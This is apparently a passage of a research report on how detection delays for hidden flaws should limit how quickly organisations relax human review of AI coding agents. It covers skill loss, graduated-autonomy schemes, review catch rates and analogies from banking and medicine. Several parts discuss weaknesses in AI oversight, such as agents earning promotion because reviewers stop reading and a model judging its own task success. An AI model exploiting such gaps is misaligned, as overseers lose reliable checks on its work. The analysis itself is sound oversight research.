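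A third study, by Okumura and colleagues (2026), followed doctors for three years after the software arrived and found that their detection rates without it did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve for other reasons over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill. The same problem affects their own trial, especially for the less experienced group, whose last phase came, on average, well over a year after the first.

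One colonoscopy study found a warning sign of lost skill and two others were reassuring, but the evidence includes no randomised comparison. The studies suggest that an organisation might check for a loss of skill by continuing to measure some work that people do without AI, though an organisation that delegates everything to AI has no such work to measure.

### A year in radiation oncology

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) follows radiation oncology staff through a year of working with AI. Dosimetrists, who plan how much radiation each part of a patient's body will receive, had begun using AI for plans they previously made by hand.

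By the ninth month, at least three of them admitted they were slower and less proficient at manual planning than a year earlier. The researchers describe these as chronic harms, which followed an "asymptomatic" period in which people's habits changed but the work still looked fine. During that period, one hospital administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?"

The researchers also saw signs of decline in quality-checking. Not everyone was affected, and some staff had developed their own routines to maintain their intuition.

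Of the human studies, this one comes closest to examining this harm, because it observed experienced people at work for long enough to see a change. But the evidence for the loss is what staff said about themselves. They may have noticed a real decline or lost confidence in a skill they still had, and interviews cannot show which. Three people's accounts also cannot establish how common the problem is. The study is better evidence of how such a loss could develop without anyone in charge noticing.

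### How fast an organisation forgets

An organisation can lose knowledge even if nobody forgets anything, because people leave. Economists have estimated how fast this happens in manufacturing, where they can measure the hours spent on each unit. Workers normally need fewer hours per aircraft as they build more. When Lockheed cut production of its L-1011 TriStar airliner in the 1970s, the hours per aircraft rose again. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, explained the increase by treating experience as a stock that grows with each aircraft built and shrinks over time. He estimated that the stock lost about 39% of its value each year.

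At that rate, half of an organisation's experience would be gone in about 17 months if nobody added to it. The same arithmetic can illustrate what partial delegation might do. Suppose a team has worked at a steady pace for years and then hands three quarters of its work to an agent. The share of its former experience that remains after *t* years is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.61^*t*,

which is 71% after one year, 53% after two and 42% after three. It eventually levels off at a quarter.

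The 39% figure applies to one company's aircraft, and nobody knows whether software teams forget at a similar rate. Part of the loss at Lockheed presumably came from workers leaving or changing jobs, which need not happen when a team adopts AI. Hours per aircraft measure efficiency, and a slower workforce might still recognise bad work.

The American nuclear weapons programme offers a well-documented case of lost know-how. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) decided to make more of it to refurbish old warheads. GAO's *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension* (2009), an audit for the US Congress, found that the agency no longer knew how. It had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, almost all the staff with production expertise had retired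 or left, and the old facilities were gone except for a small pilot plant.

The agency knew this was a serious risk. It planned to build a new plant early, practise at the pilot plant in the meantime and look into a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, which left half the planned time to relearn the process. Money for the pilot plant ran out for a while, and the agency dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

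In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with its final batches. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts an explanation from a journal published by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the material came out purer than the original. The warheads needed one of the missing impurities, so the agency had to change the process to put it back. The staff could not tell from the reconstructed process that the impurity mattered, much as group B could not tell from its documents what was important about the compiler.

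The first refurbished warhead was finished a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the additional cost at $69 million, made up as follows:

- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop a substitute after all
- $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited

The $69 million is best read as the cost of losing the knowledge and then handling the recovery badly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected to press reports that blamed the delay on retiring scientists, arguing that GAO had found terrible management, not a lack of expertise. GAO did mostly criticise management, and the plant's late opening matches the year's delay almost exactly. But the weapons agency would have had far less to manage if it had still known how to make Fogbank.

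TWZ reports that production of the original W76 warheads ended in 1989, so about 18 years passed before the discovery that the reconstructed process was wrong. For most of that time, no one needed to make Fogbank, and the lost knowledge did not affect the agency's work.

### Teams that don't understand their own code

Programmers have begun to use the term "cognitive debt" for the growing gap between what a team's software does and what the team understands about it. Cognitive debt is in people's heads, whereas technical debt is in the code, where a program can look for it. A team can therefore have a lot of cognitive debt even when its code is clean and well structured.

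The evidence on software teams is still indirect. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) cites a finding that people who worked with an autonomous coding agent reported understanding their work less well than those who used less autonomous AI. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites a review of 72 studies of computing education, in which people often completed more with AI but understood less of what they had produced. Most of these studies are of students or of individuals over short periods. They don't measure what an established team still knows about a program it has maintained for years.

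Having the AI explain its work may not be enough to prevent the loss of skill. The review of 72 studies found that AI can support explanation and debugging when teachers structure its use well, and the better learners in the randomised trials mostly asked for explanations. But those learners asked while working on a problem and then had to use the answers. When an agent automatically adds a description to each change, a person may never read it.

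The trials of learning don't show whether such documents preserve a team's knowledge. A proper test would give new developers a program whose original team had left, supply AI-written documentation to half of them, and compare how well the two groups handled a difficult change. Naur's compiler and Fogbank both suggest that good records would help but would omit things that nobody had thought worth writing down. An AI that has followed a project from the start might record more of these than people do. But it could also record a plausible reason for a decision that was made by accident, and the new team would have no way to tell that the reason was false.

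### From less review to weaker reviewers

An organisation that checks less finds fewer flaws, and its cleaner record then gives it a reason to check less again. Loss of skill strengthens this loop, because reviewers who are out of practice also miss more of the flaws in the changes they still check. Researchers have measured some parts of the loop and only inferred others:

1. **Delegation reduces practice.** This is well supported. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites a study that followed professional developers over time, in which 82% said they spent less time writing code. Their work had shifted towards checking it.
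2. **Less practice reduces skill.** Randomised trials have measured this for people learning something new, with mixed results. For skills that people already have, the evidence is the disputed colonoscopy study, the dosimetrists' own accounts and older research on automation.
3. **Less skill makes review worse.** This is mostly an inference. He and colleagues cite research showing that the ability to evaluate and debug AI output is concentrated among experienced developers. That compares different people at one time, and nobody in these studies followed the same reviewers to see whether they missed more flaws as their skills faded.
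4. **Worse review leads to still less review.** This follows from how track records work, but none of the studies has observed the whole loop in an organisation.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a year, and 20 of them contain a flaw. In the first year, reviewers catch 12 of the 20. Two years later, they are out of practice and catch 8. The number of known flaws has fallen by a third, so the agent seems to have improved, but the number of missed flaws has risen from 8 to 12. If the missed flaws take years to surface, the manager will see only the apparent improvement.

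The loop may turn out to be weak. Reviewing code is also practice, so developers who write less but review more could keep the skills that matter most for review. Some people also learn from working with AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant stayed faster during outages. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that research on earlier technologies mostly gives little reason to expect a general loss of ability.

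Losing a skill is sometimes harmless. Few people need to do long division by hand, and if agents become reliable enough to review each other's work, organisations may not need people who can review code. But an organisation that relies on human review as its safeguard still needs people with that skill.

Skill may also be lowest when the latent flaws appear. If vulnerabilities written in late 2026 last as long as the average in the archive, people will find them around the end of 2030. By then, a team that had stopped doing the work entirely and forgot as quickly as Lockheed did would have about an eighth of its original experience left for understanding and repairing them.

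## How long institutions wait before they trust a record

Many users of AI coding agents stop approving individual actions within a few months. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how people used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action, but users could let it proceed without asking. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

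These figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so none of these users had had an account for more than five months. At the pace recorded in the vulnerability archive, people would by then have found less than a tenth of the security flaws in code from a user's first session.

Only someone who averaged about five sessions a day could have reached 750 in that time. These users may have wanted more autonomy from the start, and Anthropic notes that some people may just have been adjusting the default settings to their taste. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that individuals relax as they gain experience, though the gradual rise is consistent with growing trust.

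Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. It concludes that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and it advises against rules that require a person to approve every action. That is a reasonable way to handle problems that are visible while the agent is working. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, and to stop it when it was slow or stuck. But a user watching for such problems would probably have let Devin finish its flawed file for wolfSSL, because nothing about it looked wrong.

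Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, so a session that left behind a flaw nobody had noticed would have counted as a success.

Manual approval may not have been much of a safeguard. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The August 2026 announcement said that automated checks would replace manual approval as the default on several plans. Anthropic reports that these checks matched or outperformed people on every measure it tested. Software now does the review by default on those plans, without the fatigue that affects people. But a checker that reliably stops dangerous commands may still miss a subtle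 flaw in the code the agent is writing.

### Promotion after 14 weeks or 50 actions

Some organisations have published formal rules for giving agents more freedom. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from an industry group, treats an agent like a new employee:

| Level | What the agent may do | Minimum time before promotion | Main performance requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
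| Intern | Read data and report | 2 weeks | Available over 99% of the time |
| Junior | Recommend actions for a person to approve | 4 weeks | Over 95% of recommendations accepted |
| Senior | Act, then notify people | 8 weeks | Over 99% accuracy |
| Principal | Act alone within its area | None | Demotion after any significant incident |

Every promotion also requires a record free of critical incidents, a security assessment and approval from the people responsible. An agent can reach the top level in 14 weeks.

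Only the last eight of those weeks include actions that no person approved first. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 code changes at a steady rate in that time, and nobody finds a vulnerability. With the archive's delays, the effective record size is about 18, so the record rules out only flaw rates above roughly 16%. For harms that appear immediately, the same 1,000 changes would rule out rates above 0.3%. The eight weeks are a useful test of whether the agent crashes systems or deletes files, but they provide almost no evidence about whether its code is secure.

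Another weakness of the 95% acceptance rate is that it depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, which is above this threshold. The comparison is loose, because most of those requests are probably for harmless commands, whereas a recommendation may deserve more thought. Still, an agent could qualify for promotion partly because its reviewers had stopped reading carefully.

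*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a different design. Software gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions, combining measures such as accuracy, safety and consistency. Every new agent starts in a tier where it can only read and list data, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must keep its score five points above the next tier's minimum for all 50 actions. In the top tier, with scores of 91 to 100, it has full access and people check its work only afterwards. If the safety measure drops below a set level, the agent loses permissions at once.

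AWS describes this as promoting slowly and demoting immediately. But the waiting period is measured in actions rather than time, so a faster agent completes it sooner. An agent that makes 111 changes a day, like the one in the earlier calculation, would complete 50 in about 11 hours. That may be long enough to notice refunds going to the wrong customers, but it is far too short for vulnerabilities to be discovered.

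Some features of the design partly make up for this. The software mixes artificial cases with known correct behaviour into the agent's ordinary work, so some results are available immediately. It also saves the state of a system before each action, which makes mistakes easier to undo once somebody finds them. Another signal, how often operators reject the agent's proposals, probably weakens as the agent rises. When operators reject 30% of proposals, the agent's safety score can't exceed 70, but an agent in the top tier no longer has to submit proposals.

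### A 14-day wait to slow AI research

Anthropic has adopted a waiting period for a different purpose. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors with less and less human involvement. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on this process, along with voluntary first steps by Anthropic.

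After training each new model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The commitment is an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer over time. For legislation, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially.

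The critics have mostly argued about how much delay this would create. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls the offer wholly inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which self-improvement takes six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more favorable to the idea but wants longer waits. Using a computer model of AI progress, his group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three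 and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that all these estimates are very uncertain.

A wait that slows research can also give people time to discover what is wrong with a model. How much they would discover depends on the kind of harm. For vulnerabilities, the archive curve gives the share that people would find by the end of each waiting period if the code dated from its first day:

| Waiting period | Length | Vulnerabilities found |
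|---|---|---|
| 50 actions in the AWS design, at 111 a day | 11 hours | 0.03% |
| Anthropic's wait | 14 days | 0.9% |
| Wait that Amodei proposes for legislation | 60 to 90 days | 3.9% to 5.8% |
| All levels of the Cloud Security Alliance scheme | 14 weeks | 6.3% |

None of these periods was based on an estimate of detection delay, and Anthropic's was never meant to expose flaws in code. But a model can't shorten Anthropic's period by working faster, which is an advantage over the two promotion schemes.

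### Models retire before their records mature

If institutions waited much longer, newer models would come out before the wait ended. Anthropic was already offering Claude Opus 4.6 when it published its usage study in February 2026. It then released Opus 4.7, and by August it was recommending Opus 5 for long tasks. The newest model in the series had changed at least twice in about six months.

After three months, people would have found about 6% of the vulnerabilities in code that a model wrote on its first day, and they would need 1,040 days to find half. If a new version came out every three months, the eleventh successor would be in use by then. Ordinary bugs surface sooner, but even in the Linux kernel half of them lasted more than eight months, or nearly three model versions. A company can keep using an old model for as long as its supplier offers it, but few will want to do so for three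 years.

The old model's record keeps growing more informative after the model retires, because its code is still in use. Suppose that one model makes 10,000 changes in 90 days and its successor makes another 10,000 in the next 90, with no vulnerabilities found in either set. On day 180, the successor's own record has an effective size of 294. The predecessor's has grown to 859, because its changes are on average 90 days older. The organisation then has to decide how much of the old record to count:

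| Weight given to the predecessor's record | Effective record size | Upper bound on the successor's flaw rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 294 | 1.0% |
| Half | 724 | 0.41% |
| Full | 1,153 | 0.26% |

Statisticians use such discounts when they add data from earlier clinical trials to a new one. The right discount here is a matter of judgement. Giving an earlier model's record full weight assumes that it and the new model make the same mistakes equally often. That assumption clearly fails for the search flaw that Santos de Moura and colleagues found only in the newest models, because no amount of good work by the earlier models would have been evidence about it.

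An organisation can more safely carry over to a successor model what it has learned about its own setting, because this mostly doesn't depend on the model. It includes how thoroughly the organisation's tests cover the program, how many outsiders search its code for flaws and how much damage a flaw could do. The organisation can also turn every flaw it discovers late into a test for the next version. A mistake that took two years to find in one model's code might then take an afternoon to find in its successor's, if the successor repeats it.

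The AWS design includes a similar step. After any change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools, the new version goes through a set of tests, and a single unauthorised use of a tool in a simulated attack blocks its release. But the design doesn't mention returning the agent to the lowest tier after such a change, so a new version could start with permissions its predecessor had earned.

### Bankers' bonuses

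A trader can earn a bonus this year for a decision that causes the bank large losses three years later. UK rules therefore make banks hold back part of the bonuses of "material risk takers", the staff whose decisions could seriously harm the bank. The bank pays out the held-back part over several years, a process called vesting, and can reduce what it hasn't yet paid if something goes wrong. It can also demand back money it has already paid, which is called clawback. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, introduced clawback in 2015 and required banks to be able to use it for at least seven years after awarding a bonus.

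In October 2025, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority shortened how long banks must hold back bonuses. The minimum had been seven years for some senior managers. The regulators first proposed five years, but PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) sets the minimum at four for everyone. Bonuses can now start vesting soon after the award, whereas some senior managers previously had to wait until the third year. Banks must hold back 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that.

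For a senior manager with a £1 million bonus, the new rules work like this:

1. The bank holds back 40% of £660,000, or £264,000, and 60% of the remaining £340,000, or £204,000. The total is £468,000.
2. If it pays this in four equal yearly instalments, each is £117,000.
3. After three years, only the last £117,000 is unpaid.

Under the old rules, the bank would have held back £600,000 and paid it in five equal instalments starting in the third year, so £480,000 would still have been unpaid just after the third anniversary. The change cuts the amount at risk at that point by about three quarters.

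The PRA measured the time between decisions in banks and the discovery of their bad outcomes. In recent years, 70% of these outcomes came to light within four years, but less than half did within three. This was one reason the regulators rejected banks' requests for a three-year minimum on withholding pay. It also implies that more than half of bad outcomes surface when at least three quarters of the withheld money may already have been paid.

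The 70% may be too high if the analysis was right-censored, as the Linux figures were. The policy statement gives the result of the PRA's internal analysis but not the method, so the size of any such error is unknown.

The regulators also said that a four-year period is closer to the rules in most other countries, which should help UK banks recruit, and that one period for everyone is simpler. They accept that with shorter periods, more problems could emerge after the last payment. To limit this, they expect banks to stop all vesting for anyone under investigation, and banks may also reduce awards unrelated to the year of the misconduct.

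Banks may apply the new periods to unvested bonuses from earlier years. Someone who accepted a bonus in 2023 on the understanding that it would vest over seven years could now receive the money sooner. Long waiting periods therefore depend on later officials being willing to keep them.

The banker bears most of the direct cost, by waiting for money and perhaps losing it. Shareholders bear some of it if bankers demand higher pay in compensation. There is much less evidence that deferring bonuses makes banks safer than there is about when bad outcomes surface. The PRA's figures show how long a bank would need to withhold money to be able to punish a mistake, but not whether the threat of losing that money prevents mistakes. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) finds in a theoretical model that moderate deferral can make managers handle risk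 more carefully, depending partly on how quickly information about their decisions arrives, but that very strict requirements backfire. Foster and Young showed that postponing fund managers' bonuses does not weed out the unskilled ones if nobody can see what investments they hold.

The comparison with AI fails first because an agent has no bonus to lose. Somebody else would have to risk losing money, such as the company that supplies the agent or the manager who decided to stop reviewing its work. UK banks must already consider cutting the pay of responsible people further up the management chain when something goes wrong, and that rule could cover the manager. A customer could hold back part of a supplier's fee for four years. At the archive's pace, people would find about 62% of vulnerabilities in that time.

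Banks and the AI schemes also postpone different things. A bank defers part of the trader's pay but lets the trader keep trading, under limits and supervision that continue even after a good year. The AI schemes delay permission to act alone, and once the agent has that permission, the only leverage left is the threat of demotion.

### Medicines after approval

Regulators approve most new drugs after trials with hundreds or a few thousand patients. If a side effect harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no case. So doctors, patients and manufacturers keep reporting suspected harms after approval, and regulators can order further studies, add warnings or take the drug off the market.

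*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one safety event. The 123 events comprised 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label) and 59 public safety communications from the FDA. Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

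The 4.2-year delay for drugs is close to the four-year average for software vulnerabilities, but the causes differ. A drug's harm may surface late because it takes years to develop in each patient, or because it is so rare that hundreds of thousands of people have to take the drug before anyone sees a pattern. Wider use speeds up the discovery of rare harms, but when a harm is slow to develop, wider use mostly increases the number of people harmed. The 4.2 years also include the time the regulator takes to investigate before it acts.

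Most of these events did not mean that approval had been a mistake. Only 3 of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, and a new warning often lets doctors keep prescribing a drug to the patients who benefit most. The study shows that surveillance finds serious problems that trials missed, but it can't show how many problems surveillance also misses, because doctors and patients don't report every harm.

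Safety events were more common among drugs that had received accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an early indicator, such as tumour shrinkage, if it runs further trials to confirm that patients benefit. The regulator postpones final approval, and patients bear the risk in the meantime. The company pays for the trials but also earns money from sales, so it may be in no hurry to finish them.

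A newer study followed what happened to such promises. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017:

| Outcome after more than five years | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still undecided | 7 |

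The confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. The regulator had given some uses regular approval without that evidence, usually because another indirect measure had improved. Conditional approval did lead to the removal of 10 uses that would otherwise have stayed on the market, which is evidence that it can work. But the early indicator was followed by a proven benefit less than half the time, even though specialists had chosen it to predict one. Early indicators for AI-written code, such as static analysis warnings, have been tested far less.

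Drug surveillance also relies on conditions that AI agents mostly lack. A medicine approved in 2010 is still the same medicine in 2017, so seven years of reports cover one product, while a coding agent may change models twice in six months. Patients in different hospitals take the same drug, and their reports go to a regulator that can combine them. Two companies that use the same AI model may give it different instructions, tools and code, and neither has to tell the other when it finds a flaw. If each company finds one flaw a year and treats it as an isolated accident, nobody will be able to see that the model is making the same mistake across companies.

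## How detection delay should limit the reduction of review

An organisation that wants to base its waiting period on detection delay must first decide how low an agent's flaw rate has to be before review stops being worth its cost. A simple rule is to keep reviewing as long as

*p* × *c* × *H* > *k*.

Here *p* is the upper bound on the chance that an action is harmful, *c* is the chance that review catches the harm, *H* is the size of the harm, and *k* is the cost of one review.

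Suppose a review takes a developer half an hour and costs $50. It catches half of all vulnerabilities, and each one that gets through costs the company $100,000 on average. Review breaks even when *p* is 50 / (0.5 × 100,000), or 0.1%, so the company can stop reviewing once the agent's record rules out a higher flaw rate. The figures are invented, and the rule and the waiting times below are an illustration, not an established standard.

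Factories have a similar rule for inspecting parts. According to Michel Baudin (2017), the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986 that a factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above a tipping point, and none otherwise. The tipping point is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Papadakis, a quality engineer, applied the rule to several manufacturing cases and found that it matched what the factories did. In some cases, the process never became good enough for full inspection to end.

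Papadakis notes that Deming's rule assumes continuous monitoring, which shows when a factory process has gone wrong. A company has no such signal for an agent's hidden flaws, so it has to use an upper bound on the defect rate instead of a measured rate. It also has to allow for *c*, because reviewers miss many flaws.

### From a flaw rate to a waiting time

Ruling out flaw rates above 0.1% takes an effective record size of 3 / 0.001, or 3,000. If the agent makes about 111 changes a day and nobody finds a flaw in any of them, the wait depends on the detection delay as follows:

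| Mean delay before discovery | Clean days needed | Changes made by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 3,000 |
| 150 days | 100 | 11,100 |
| 1,501 days, as in the vulnerability archive | 294 | 32,700 |

A company that ignored the detection delay would stop reviewing after 27 days, when it should have waited almost ten months. The wait grows roughly with the square root of the delay, so finding flaws ten times as fast shortens the wait only to about a third.

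Using a faster agent has a similar effect. At 1,111 changes a day, it would need about 91 clean days instead of 294, but by then it would have made about 101,000 changes. If one in every 1,000 changes contained a flaw, about 98 flaws would still be hidden, compared with about 30 for the slower agent.

These figures ignore the effect of review on the record. Suppose reviewers catch half of the flaws and repair them without recording them. Only the other half can surface later, so the clean record is partly due to the reviewers, and the wait rises to about 420 days. But if the reviewers log every flaw they catch, and they have caught none, the wait drops to about 53 days, because half of any flaws would have come to light immediately. Keeping a log can therefore shorten the wait by most of a year, provided the company knows that its reviewers catch half of the flaws.

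### How much reviewers catch

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review a 160-line change that let users register for a website. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities in it. One wrote users' passwords and email addresses to a log whenever a certain database error occurred, and the other protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers have long been able to break. Some participants received no instructions about security, while others were told to look for security problems:

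| Instructions | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 46% | 57% |

One sentence of instruction made a large difference, and the checklist had no measurable further effect. About half of the participants who were looking for security problems still missed the password leak, although the 160 lines contained everything they needed to find it. The participants didn't know the program and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But many real vulnerabilities depend on code outside the change and are harder to spot.

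Developers who work with AI don't seem to look much harder for security problems. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on 14 observed coding sessions in which AI assistants wrote code with security problems that the task description didn't mention. Two participants caught such problems, one by reading the code and the other by asking the assistant whether it had further concerns. The remaining 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with vulnerable code.

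AI reviewers have improved quickly. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, found that Copilot often missed critical vulnerabilities and mostly commented on style and typing errors. A year later, Yang and colleagues gave eight newer models 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A model got credit only if it explained what was actually wrong. The results for five of the eight were:

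| Model | Vulnerabilities found | Cost per review | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 56% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

All of these vulnerabilities were already public by the time of the test, so they may be easier to find than those still hidden, and some may have been in the models' training data. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but described the wrong fault, which could lead a developer to fix something else.

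All eight models missed the same 23 of the 265 vulnerabilities. If their mistakes had been unrelated, we would expect all eight to miss fewer than one. Adding more AI reviewers therefore helps only up to a point. Models found about half of the logic errors but nearly three quarters of the memory-handling errors, and they did worse when the cause was spread over many files.

A model can also catch many of its own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 pieces of AI-written code that a mathematical tool had proved vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review it. The models flagged 70 of them. They evidently had much of the knowledge needed to avoid these flaws but hadn't used it while writing the code.

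### Whether human review is worth keeping

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should replace mandatory human review. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on code review, and a change often waits more than a day for a response. Monperrus expects people who review AI-written code to approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. He proposes that independent agents review most changes, while humans still approve high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code.

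The decision rule supports part of this. The following table keeps the invented harm of $100,000 and uses the catch rates above:

| Type of review | Cost | Chance of catching a flaw | Flaw rate below which it stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with no instructions about security | $50 | 3% | 1.7% |
| A person looking for security problems | $50 | 46% | 0.11% |
| GPT-6 sol alone | $0.60 | 76% | 0.0008% |
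| GPT-6 sol, plus ten minutes for a person to read its report | $17.27 | 76% | 0.023% |

At these prices, AI review is worth keeping even if the agent has a very good record. The company could justify dropping the $0.60 review only if the effective record size reached about 380,000. Human review that catches 3% of flaws is hard to justify, but stopping it wouldn't mean the agent had become trustworthy. The flaws would still be there, and the company would need a better way to find them.

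The rule is less clear when a person reviews code after an AI model has checked it. The value of that review depends on the person's chance of catching flaws the model missed, which none of these experiments measured. That chance could be high if people and models tend to miss different flaws. But Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, found that an AI review influences where people look. In the experiment, 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. Those who started from a GPT-4 review kept 89% of its points and mostly looked at the places it had marked. They found more minor problems than people working alone, but did not find a greater number of serious ones.

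The developers didn't save time either, even when the researchers gave them a complete list of the planted faults and presented it as AI output, because they still had to check each point. GPT-4 is now old, but a better model would not necessarily change how people read its reports. An organisation that wants a person's independent judgement should probably get it before showing that person the AI review.

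### Human work and the cost of waiting

Programmers' mistakes also take years to surface, and a company that demanded a 0.1% bound from each programmer would trust almost no one. Someone who makes two changes a day would need about seven and a half clean years to reach an effective record size of 3,000. Companies trust programmers sooner because they have other evidence, such as training, references and long experience with people doing similar work. Companies can reasonably use other evidence about an agent too, including the records of earlier models and tests on known flaws. But an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, which few programmers could do.

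Waiting also has a price. Between day 27 and day 294, the company in the example would carry out about 29,700 reviews at a cost of $1.48 million. Whether that is a good use of money depends on the agent's true flaw rate:

| True flaw rate | Flaws that the extra reviews catch | Harm avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.5 | $0.15 million | $1.3 million lost |
| 1% | 148 | $14.8 million | $13.3 million saved |

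An agent with the higher flaw rate has a 76% chance of still having a clean record on day 27, so a clean record barely helps to tell the two agents apart. If these two flaw rates were the only possibilities, waiting would be worthwhile as long as the chance that the agent had the higher one was more than about 1 in 11. An organisation with good reasons to expect a low flaw rate could use its best estimate for *p* instead of the upper bound and stop sooner. One with a new kind of agent and little experience should be more cautious.

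The calculation also assumes that full human review is the only way to learn about the agent. Several methods that take less effort can provide some of the same evidence.

### Deep review of a random share

Suppose the company picks some changes at random each day and examines them thoroughly enough to catch 80% of any flaws. On the same assumptions as the 294-day figure, and if the deep reviews also find nothing, the wait becomes:

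| Share of changes under deep review | Clean days needed |
|---|---|
| None | 294 |
| 5% | 240 |
| 10% | 196 |
| 20% | 137 |

After the company stops reviewing everything, it still needs to know the flaw rate, and the main purpose of sampling here is to measure it. Deming considered sampling a waste of money because it lets through the defects in all the parts that nobody inspects. His criticism is fair when sampling is used to catch flaws.

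*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan by the engineer H. F. Dodge for inspecting manufactured goods. Inspectors check every item until a set number in a row are free of defects, then check only a random fraction, and return to checking everything if they find a defect. The US military standard *MIL-STD-1916* also requires full inspection to resume if production stops for more than three operating days or the items' configuration changes. If inspectors find a critical defect during sampling, they must also go back and inspect everything made since the last good item.

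Most of these provisions would suit AI agents. A new model version is a change of configuration, so it should restore full review, at least for a while. After a serious vulnerability, the company should recheck the agent's earlier changes for the same mistake. But an inspector can often see at once whether a part is defective, whereas 500 clean code reviews in a row are evidence only about the kinds of flaws that reviewers can catch. If 9% of vulnerabilities are of a kind that no available reviewer notices, deep review won't reveal those any sooner.

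### Planting faults to test the reviewers

All these calculations depend on knowing how much review catches. One way to measure this is fault seeding, which Harlan Mills of IBM developed in 1972. *Software Quality* explains that one member of a team secretly adds known faults to a program and the others look for faults. The method assumes that they find the same share of real faults as of planted ones.

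For example, suppose a company plants 50 vulnerabilities, and its reviewers find 20 of them along with 12 real ones. If the reviewers also caught 40% of the real vulnerabilities, there are an estimated 30 (12 / 0.4), of which 18 are still hidden. But if the planted vulnerabilities were twice as easy to find as the real ones, the reviewers caught only 20% of the real ones, and 48 of an estimated 60 are still hidden.

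Planted faults tend to be easier to find than real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) compared artificial and naturally occurring bugs using eight fuzzers and found that the artificial ones typically took less time to discover. A better test would reuse real vulnerabilities from a project's past, as Yang and colleagues did, though a reviewer may recognise a famous one.

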